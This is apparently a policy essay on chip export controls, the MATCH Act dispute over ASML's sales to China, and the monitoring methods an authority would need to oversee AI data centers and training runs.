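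Enforcement also depends on what the seller and BIS can find out. The license duty applies when the sender has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and a Chinese customer can rent through a company in another country that conceals its owners. The rule partly addresses this by presuming that an exporter knows of a prohibited use when a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose its ownership. The presumption is less useful against an operator that gives a false answer, which an exporter or an official would have to check. Inspecting Malaysia's 117 data centers would be a lot of work for any agency. Political support for enforcement has also been uneven. Shortly before the rule came out, Axios reported that Trump had ordered a crackdown on illegal chip flows to China and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held it up, as 황 recounts.

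The rule also has a geographical gap. BIS says the rule targets computing power in foreign data centers, and the license duty arises when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company over the internet involves neither, so the data-center provision does not appear to cover it. This leaves out the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. American authorities can reach domestic operators more easily than foreign ones, but they would need a different legal tool.

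### The customer's address and the customer's work

Even perfect compliance would leave most uses of AI chips ungoverned, because the rule distinguishes customers mainly by where they or their parent companies are headquartered. A company based in Canada or India could rent 100,000 GPUs in a foreign data center and train a model that helped people make biological weapons, and the data-center provision would not require anyone to ask about it. According to 황, the draft reported before publication would have had data centers check both who their customers were and what they used Blackwell-class or better chips for. BIS based the final license requirement on the customer's headquarters.

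The recommender exemption does depend on purpose, and it shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. A Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s under the exemption and switch them to training a language model a month later. To notice, the operator would have to monitor the customer's work, or at least look for changes in how heavily the customer used the chips and how the chips exchanged data.

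The threshold also restricts training much more than the use of finished models. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a listed customer that stays below the limit can't train a leading model there. But the same chips could run 47 copies of one of the largest openly available models, at 16 chips per copy. Because the copies would not need to communicate, a customer could rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators and run 920 copies in total, while every operator stayed within the rule.

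A government could in principle attach further conditions to the supply of new chips, such as requiring operators to keep records of large training runs, test the models they host or let inspectors examine their older clusters. The November rule shows that the United States is willing to use future deliveries to influence how existing chips are used, and the banks' reaction suggests that buyers' partners find the threat credible. But the largest buyers are American companies, which need no export license for chips they use at home, so BIS cannot withhold deliveries to their domestic data centers.

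## How much of the world the leverage covers, and how long it may last

The leverage over new chips works through companies that answer to different governments. The United States has authority over Nvidia and Micron, the Netherlands over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, South Korea over SK Hynix and Samsung, and Japan over toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. The leverage is "near-global" only if these governments act together, and in 2026 two of them were in open dispute.

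### The dispute over ASML's sales to China

Export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but the company still sells some older DUV immersion machines there. Members of Congress want to end those sales through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The House sponsor's summary, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, says the bill would ban the sale of immersion machines to any buyer in China. The bill would also restrict exports, servicing and technical support to all factories of five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Supporters want allied toolmakers to face the same limits as American ones. The advocacy group FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) says the Netherlands, Japan and other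 suppliers would have 150 days to match American restrictions.

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version of the bill that its sponsor put to a House committee in April 2026, would give allies 240 days to adopt equivalent controls. American agencies would start negotiating with allies as soon as the act became law. Within 90 days, they would also have to identify the machines that count as chokepoints and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to bring that country's machines under American law. A machine would qualify if it contained any controlled American content or a single chip presumed to come from American technology. Practically every modern chipmaking machine would meet that test. The law would exempt factories in China that foreign companies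 already own, and it would expire after five years.

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act's method as well as its scope. "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect," Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on November 25, quoted in The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The next day, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "too far", partly because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips. He added that the Netherlands would try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government's immediate aim was to get the bill removed from the annual defense act. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that including it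 there had made its passage much more likely.

Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, judges that the bill had seemed unlikely to become law until the Megaspeed affair. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defense act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress hoped to vote before its holiday recess. Even if the bill passes, Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over how strictly to apply it.

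China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). At the pace of the second and third quarters of 2026, a fifth of ASML's sales would be about €8.4 billion a year, so $9 billion would be nearly all of its Chinese business. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss of 10 percent of 2028 revenue, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

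### What control of ASML gave the Netherlands

The two governments had a similar argument between 2022 and 2024. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, drawing on interviews with former senior officials from both governments. The study examines whether control of a chokepoint lets a medium-sized country change what a great power does. ASML should be the easiest case, since nobody else makes EUV machines and only Nikon competes with it in DUV immersion.

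The negotiations were about which immersion machines ASML could sell to China. The rules classify these machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns each circuit pattern with the one before it. A lower number means greater precision, which is especially important to a factory that splits a fine pattern across several exposures.

| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
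| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit immersion sales to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licenses for machines with overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims jurisdiction over Dutch machines between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometers if they are going to advanced chip factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires licenses for those machines too, which ends the American claim |
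| December 2024 | United States | Applies foreign direct product rules to re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The Netherlands seems to have had some leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, and a senior Commerce Department official called that step "a down payment" toward allied cooperation. The Dutch government also issued licenses in September 2023 that let ASML keep shipping its better immersion machines to China until January 2024.

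Dylan concludes that the Dutch nevertheless had little leverage. The two sides had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licenses soon after American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one former official called it a "pistol on the table". The United States held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

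The study attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States. ASML makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in San Diego. If the Netherlands held back machines, the United States could hold back parts, and it could also retaliate through finance or security. Dylan argues that a country gets leverage from a chokepoint only if the other side can't easily find a substitute, would lose more than the country itself, and can't force it to back down by escalating. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

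These are former officials' recollections about a threat the Dutch never made, and American officials may prefer to remember that they were in charge. American demands may also have been modest enough that the Netherlands had no reason to threaten anything. The MATCH Act would require more, so it would be a harder test. Still, the evidence suggests that Washington needs Dutch consent less than the list of suppliers implies. If so, the United States has most of the leverage and can use it on nearly everyone else. A Dutch government that wanted to slow American AI companies by withholding EUV machines would be in a much weaker position.

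### ASML's warning about substitutes

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, accepts controls on the most advanced machines but argues against going much further. In November 2026, he said on *Future Proof*, a program by the news outlet Semafor, that a country with no hope of buying a technology would double or triple its efforts to develop it (观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机：出口老一代的，中国就不加速创新* (2026)). ASML has had close to 100 percent of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years. Fouquet wants to keep selling China machines more than a decade behind the best, because its chipmakers would then keep depending on Western equipment. Months earlier, he had compared a complete cutoff to leaving someone in a desert without food, and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" (Global Times).

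ASML earns money from the sales it is defending, so the argument needs outside support. Fouquet has also emphasized the opposite effect, saying in September 2024 that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese chipmaking (Sterling 2024, *ASML CEO*). Both claims can be true, because a ban can reduce what Chinese factories make this year and increase what Chinese toolmakers can sell them in 2032. However, China has had a strong motive to develop its own lithography since it lost access to EUV in 2019. The argument therefore depends on how much losing immersion machines as well would speed up that work, which Fouquet has not estimated.

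The committee version of the bill partly addresses this objection. Its list of restricted factories includes those of every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, so allied companies could not sell them parts. The bill would make substitutes more profitable but also harder to build.

### How many chips China can make without the coalition

Chinese chip production is an exception to this leverage. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or slightly more than a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled and rented chips. Some of that was Nvidia hardware they had bought legally. Assuming China exported few AI chips of its own, its factories had therefore made at most about a twentieth of the world's total.

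This exception would shrink as a share of the world total unless China's production grew quickly. If the world total keeps growing at recent rates, it will go from 20 million to 53 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and China would need to add about 1.65 million that year to keep a 5 percent share. That is more than the upper estimate of everything its factories had made by the end of 2025.

Lithography is one reason to doubt that they can grow so fast. After American officials questioned whether ASML had secretly sold EUV machines to China, the company listed 314 working machines and 26 retired ones, none in mainland China (驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026)). Immersion machines can produce chips down to the 7-nanometer generation, but 5-nanometer and later generations need EUV. China's own immersion machine is further behind. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转*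 (2026) reports that a 28-nanometer model from a Shanghai company entered volume production in 2026, but not how many the company makes or how well they work.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. A survey's rounded figures imply that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together earned at least 99.5 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, though the survey may have omitted Chinese companies. Since the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese chip designers have had to rely on old stocks, smuggled or exempt memory, and whatever domestic companies can supply.

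Chinese production is therefore a small exception to upstream control if the aim is to keep China from catching up, but a much larger one if the aim is to prevent any dangerous use. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents a year from Chinese factories could run thousands of copies of a large model, and no foreign supplier could prevent this.

### Selling the leverage

The United States may also trade its leverage for something else. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts that when the Trump administration relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it put a 25 percent tariff on the chips. The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed and has more memory.

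If Nvidia sold Chinese companies 500,000 H200s at $26,000 each, a 25 percent tariff on the $13 billion in sales would bring in $3.25 billion. The buyers would increase the compute they legally owned by nearly half. A later president could refuse the next shipment, but the first 500,000 chips would stay in China. A government that trades away a chip control makes a permanent concession in return for something, such as a tariff or a promise about trade, that may last only as long as the current agreement.

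There may be a case for such sales. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at a Semafor event in November 2026 that America needs to have the best technology and needs other countries to use it. But he also acknowledged that exporting more AI chips could help foreign developers compete with American models.

The sales also make it harder to win allied support. Chatham House calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns that the changes make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. If the United States asks the Dutch to give up ASML's immersion lithography business in China, a Dutch minister can reasonably answer that Washington is licensing Nvidia's chips for sale there.

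### China's answer in minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. In 2025 it responded to American trade measures with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. European companies also lost supplies. Reiners thinks Beijing would probably retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines, partly to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act becomes law.

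Dylan's three conditions suggest that China is better placed than the Netherlands to use a chokepoint. Manufacturers can't quickly replace China's rare earths, and its far larger economy could better withstand escalation. It is less clear that the other side would lose more than China, because a long embargo would deprive Chinese mines of customers and encourage new mines elsewhere. Fouquet's argument about substitutes would therefore apply to China too.

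Retaliation of this kind makes denying China chips more damaging, even though it doesn't give China more of them, and the damage may fall on countries that gain little from the denial. Reiners points out that European governments don't share Washington's interest in weakening Chinese AI companies, whose models give Europe an alternative to American ones. A coalition may not last as long as its technical advantage if some members suffer more than others for a goal that isn't theirs.

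### The lithography machines already in China

The problem of existing chips also applies to the machines that make them. ASML sold Chinese factories many immersion machines before the controls tightened. China's share of its immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, according to Dylan's figures. HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026) repeats an unattributed estimate that Chinese companies have accumulated more than 300 DUV systems. The number is uncertain, but years of purchases on this scale have very likely left a large stock.

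Slow negotiations gave China time to add to its stock of DUV machines. Reports cited by Dylan put shipments to China at 21 machines in October 2023 and 16 in November, while the two governments were still putting their January deal into effect. The committee version of the MATCH Act allows a 60-day extension of its 240-day deadline. At the pace of those two months, ASML could ship roughly 160 to 210 more machines in 300 days. The bill mentions the risk that China would use an extension to stockpile.

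Old machines differ from old chips in one important way. If a country can't buy more chips, its stock of compute stops growing. If it can't buy more machines, its factories still add chips every year. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and its installed machines can make another 500,000 a year. The table shows its total stock, ignoring retired chips, for three rates at which the machines might lose output:

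| Years without new machines | Output stays level | Output falls 5% a year | Output falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 2.5 million | 2.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 3.3 million | 2.7 million |
| 10 | 6.0 million | 5.0 million | 3.2 million |

The stock can grow without limit if output stays level. If output falls by a fraction d each year, the factories can never add more than 500,000/d in total, which is 2.5 million at 20 percent and 10 million at 5 percent. A ban on new machines therefore limits the stock much more when the old machines wear out quickly, and a supplier can make them wear out faster by refusing to service them.

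This is why ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats the servicing clause as the critical part of the bill. The committee version defines servicing broadly to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, all of which would need a license at the listed factories.

Fouquet doubts that refusing to service the machines would have much effect. If ASML's engineers left, he said, someone else would immediately start servicing them under another brand, and ASML would no longer know how the machines were running. He added that this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment and that the factories kept working (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*).

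He may overstate this. ASML's large service revenue suggests that chipmakers could not easily get the same help elsewhere, and a lithography machine may be harder for outsiders to maintain than the equipment Fouquet had in mind. Dylan describes repairs that engineers can learn only through experience, although his example comes from EUV machines, which China doesn't have. Immersion machines are an older technology, and Chinese factories have had years to learn about them. They could also take parts from some machines to keep others running. A servicing ban would probably reduce output, but it is unknown whether the loss would be closer to 5 or 20 percent a year. The government could try the ban only once, because Chinese factories that learned to do without ASML would still know how if the company returned.

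### Is the chokepoint permanent?

Chatham House argues that it is outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint for AI development. It gives three reasons: smugglers get around the controls, developers get more out of the hardware they have, and countries benefit from AI largely by using it widely, which often takes only small models. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals while export controls limited Chinese companies' access to compute.

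People who think the leverage will last point to how far behind the substitutes are. In early 2025, Fouquet put China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology (DIGITIMES Asia's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*). Closing that gap may take less time than it took the pioneer to open it, because a follower knows which approach works and can hire people who have used it. Still, ASML took five years to get from its current EUV platform to the first system for high-volume manufacturing, and a Chinese company that demonstrated a prototype tomorrow would probably also need several years to reach high-volume manufacturing.

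The two views partly address different questions. Only the smuggling argument concerns whether China can get chips. The other two arguments concern how much chips matter, and they could be correct even if no Chinese company ever built an EUV machine. Settling each part of the disagreement would therefore take different evidence.

The most useful figure for tracking substitutes would be the growth of Chinese AI chip production, measured in H100-equivalents and limited to chips whose dies and memory both come from Chinese factories. The compute sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and Chinese factories make 5 percent of it now, doubling their output every year would still reduce their share to 1.6 percent in five years, while tripling it would raise their share to 12.4 percent. Announcements of new machines are weak evidence of this growth, because a machine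 that prints a few good chips in a laboratory may be years from printing them cheaply. The committee version of the MATCH Act sensibly counts a machine as a chokepoint only while no country of concern makes one "in high volume" with capabilities comparable to the market leader's.

Researchers could judge how much hardware matters by tracking how far Chinese models trail the leading ones. In October 2026, the best open-weight Chinese model was six or seven months behind the leading closed models at cybersecurity tasks. If that gap stays the same while China's share of the world's compute keeps falling, Chatham House is right that developers can work around a shortage of chips. If the gap grows to two or three years, the shortage matters more than Chatham House supposes. Researchers would have to account for chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad, because a model trained on a large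 cluster in Malaysia is not evidence that developers can manage with fewer chips.

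## What oversight of data centers would require, and how much exists

If a Chinese developer trains a model on a rented cluster in Malaysia, the evidence is in the data center and the operator's customer records, which chipmakers and export officials don't normally see. Downstream oversight would give an authority access to such evidence. The authority would need to find the chips, identify their owners and users, determine what kind of work the chips are doing, and be able to stop that work.

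Two proposals describe these tasks in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival governments could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI without exposing models, code or data. Many of the methods would also work within one country.

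| Task | Method | Readiness | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Declarations, sales records, satellites, inspections | Usable now for large sites | Yes, but small clusters are hard to find |
| Find the chips | Location checks built into chips | Possible, but security is weak | Only partly |
| Know the owner | Register of chips | Usable now | Yes, if owners declare them |
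| Know the user | Customer identification by cloud companies | Usable now | Yes |
| Know the work | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now, reliability unclear | Yes |
| Know the work | Power meters, network taps, re-running work | Needs more research | Yes, with added equipment |
| Know the work | Security features inside chips | Not yet secure enough | Some chips would need replacing |
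| Stop the work | Cutting power, closing accounts | Usable now | Yes, at known sites |
| Stop the work | Remote shutdown built into chips | Unproven | Mostly no |

### Finding the chips

Large data centers are hard to hide because a site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has electrical substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Outsiders already do much of the work of detecting them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track sites, and in September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would be roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

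If the world had about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, about 17 million of them were at sites that Epoch AI did not yet cover. Many of those sites are probably easy to find too, since Epoch was still adding sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

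The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would need to reach that limit, running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, and how Scher and colleagues rate three methods a government could use to find clusters in its own territory:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Satellites | Sales records | Inspections |
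|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

Inspectors still need to know which buildings to visit. A site's power use can suggest candidates, but an aluminum smelter may draw as much power as a data center. Inspectors might therefore have to visit every smelter to make sure none had become a data center. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods, because a determined government could build underground or underwater.

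Finding smaller clusters relies more on paperwork. Owners would have to declare their chips, and governments would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Even a secret government program probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and gather them into monitored sites. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

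Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments could make this easier by offering cheap electricity or buying the chips. The limit of 16 H100s is low enough that training beyond 10²⁴ operations on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. Few individuals own that many, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. However, 16 H100s can run one of the largest open models, so a single copy could run unmonitored under the treaty.

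### Chips that report where they are

A chip could also help an authority check its location. A server at a known site sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

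If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply from a chip within 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers and can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the signing key, because anyone who extracts it can copy it to a device in Singapore, which can then send replies in place of a chip in Shanghai.

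Scher and Thiergart expected this method to require either new chips or a second processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering. A software update could add a weaker version to chips already in use, but owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues therefore think software tracking would work better against private smugglers than against governments. They cite an estimate that security mechanisms able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop.

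### What concentrated ownership makes easier

Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

This concentration would make a register much easier to start. All five companies are American, so a single government could require them to report, and they already need detailed equipment records to run their businesses. If suppliers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by then, a rule for these five companies would cover about 14 million. Inspecting their largest sites would not take many people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and doing the same at Epoch AI's 86 sites would take 172 inspectors.

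It helps much less with the chips that an authority would most want to find. The remaining 29 percent belongs to many owners in many countries, and an owner who wants to avoid oversight is more likely to be among them. This share amounts to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Four of the five companies rent out chips on a large scale, so even a complete register of the hardware they own might not identify who is training models on it. The same companies develop AI models or invest in developers, which gives them a reason to interpret reporting rules in their own favor. An authority that relied on their reports would need a way to check them.

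### Identifying the customer

A cloud company can identify its customers much as a bank does. Before opening a large account, the company would ask for the customer's legal name, country, owners and source of payment, and it would check again if the customer's use grew. These checks require no new hardware and work equally well for chips of any age. Cloud companies already collect some of this information for billing.

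A customer can get around these checks by using a front company, or by renting through a reseller so that the cloud company sees only the reseller's name. It can also divide its work among many providers, which could also keep it under the November rule's threshold. Each provider then sees a small part of the work, and only an authority that combines their records can see the total.

Reporting duties could also help establish who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud company or host government should be able to notice a violation sooner than a foreign inspector. If the company reports it, suspicion falls mainly on the customer, but if inspectors later find a violation the company didn't report, they have reason to suspect the company as well.

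### Working out what the chips are doing

Knowing a customer's name does not reveal whether its chips are training a language model or forecasting the weather. Baker and colleagues propose that owners and users of large clusters declare what they are doing, and that inspectors then check four things:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
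- There are no undeclared clusters.

A violator will try to evade whichever check is easiest to fool, so three strong checks add little protection if the fourth is weak. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 30 percent, a careful violator faces roughly a 30 percent chance of detection.

One approach combines power meters with repeated computations. The operator gives inspectors records of a training run, and they rerun randomly chosen parts on chips they trust to check that the results approximately match. They also use the power meters to estimate the site's total computation. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, the site could not also have run a large secret project.

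Such accounting is difficult because it must be very precise. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach the draft treaty's training limit in 1.2 days, about 4 percent of a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for only 95 percent of the site's activity, the operator could have hidden a prohibited run in the remainder. At a site with 100,000 H100s, leaving even half a percent unaccounted for would be enough to hide one. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit rules under which a fairly small amount of undeclared computing does no great harm.

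They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps signed records of what it ran | Attackers may break the security, and a flaw in the hardware can't be repaired |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
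| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use with declared work | Results are imprecise, and operators might fake records |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | A violator may use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

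Chips with the relevant security features already exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that the chips would withstand an attack by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip with a high security certification. If chips already installed had similar flaws, their owners might have to replace them, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

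Network taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because inspectors can add these devices to existing chips and help choose who makes them. Precise results might require one device for every chip, or millions in total. Most of the specific research problems had received little or no work as of early 2025. Methods that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might reveal a violation. This protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the work.

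### Allowing inference but not training

Inspectors who only need to know whether a site is training a large model may be able to limit its network instead of examining its work. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different data and then exchange an update for every weight in the model, whereas a cluster running a finished model only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think operators could set this up with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

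If a model's update takes up a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, each exchange over a one-gigabit-per-second connection between groups takes 2.2 hours, and 10,000 exchanges take about two and a half years. The same connection could carry the text of a great many conversations.

Better methods of distributed training would weaken this limit. If the groups could work separately for 100 steps between exchanges, the exchanges would take only about nine days in total. This is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research on such methods. Barnett suggests internet providers could also look for traffic patterns typical of distributed training, but expects skilled adversaries might disguise them.

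Even if inspectors could always tell training from inference, they would not know what people do with finished models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI system than to check that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Baker and colleagues' methods cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and most were not designed to detect a few copies of a model running on a few servers.

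### Stopping the work

A government that knows where a cluster is and has the legal authority can order the operator to disconnect it or close a customer's account, however old the chips are. The draft treaty requires a shutdown whenever inspectors can't be sufficiently sure what the chips are doing. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. Barnett treats a shutdown as a last resort, because the owner would also lose the benefits of running existing models.

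The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Gathering chips into fewer sites would make them easier to watch and, if a government broke the treaty, easier for others to disable.

Designers could instead build the control into the chip. Under one proposal, offline licensing, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed approval, so a chip moved to a secret site would soon be of little use. But whoever controlled the approvals could also shut down a rival's hospitals and banks that depended on those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Most chips already sold would need extra hardware or replacement before such a system could control them reliably.

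Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips. Without chips or the factories that make them, a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that kept its data centers could begin a prohibited project quickly. They chose monitoring instead to preserve the benefits of existing AI, so their plan depends on other governments noticing a violation and acting in time.

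### When the inspectors come from a rival country

A domestic regulator can usually enter a building and demand records. It is harder for the United States and China to verify that the other has no secret clusters. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft would therefore let both governments gather their own intelligence and request inspections of suspicious sites. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve, in writing and on site, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

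Arms control offers precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed continuous monitoring of former missile factories. But the inspectors at those factories stayed outside and checked the vehicles that left. From outside a data center, inspectors could measure power and heat but would learn little about whether its chips were training a prohibited model.

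Military sites are a particular obstacle. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less foreign access there, although other members might consider this unfair. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They outline a gradual route. Early on, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on the locations and capacities of data centers that run their most consequential systems. Those reports would be useful even if no treaty followed, because each government could compare them with its own satellite images and intelligence.

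### What current law requires

The best-known AI safety laws apply to model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and places similar duties on large developers. Neither law requires data centers to register their chips or cloud companies to identify their customers.

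California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required cluster operators to identify customers renting enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut off those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 left these duties out.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. They also had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had also proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it had not finished that rule when the administration changed. The November 2026 export rule covers some customers of data centers abroad but creates no register of data centers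 in the United States.

The European Union's AI Act also regulates developers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. Developers of these models must secure the physical infrastructure the models run on, so the law affects data centers indirectly.

Europe's closest thing to a register of data centers is the Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires all sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except defense sites, to report their energy use each year. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, about 400 H100s would reach the threshold. The reports would help an authority find buildings, but they were designed to measure efficiency and do not list AI chips or their users.

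China licenses companies that sell data-center and cloud services, and its Counterterrorism Law requires internet companies to check customers' identities. Developers must register certain AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. This requirement depends on the service and its audience, so it may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

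Countries that host data centers have different priorities. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required 30 days' notice from anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. This helps officials notice chips leaving the country but doesn't show who is using the chips that stay. In 2024, Singapore's parliament voted to let the government impose security duties on major cloud and data-center companies, including a duty to report serious incidents. In 2025, Norway began requiring data-center operators to register.

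| Place | Who reports a data center? | Who identifies a customer? | Who reports a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty in the laws above | Parties covered by export rules, for some foreign sites | No advance notice under the two state laws |
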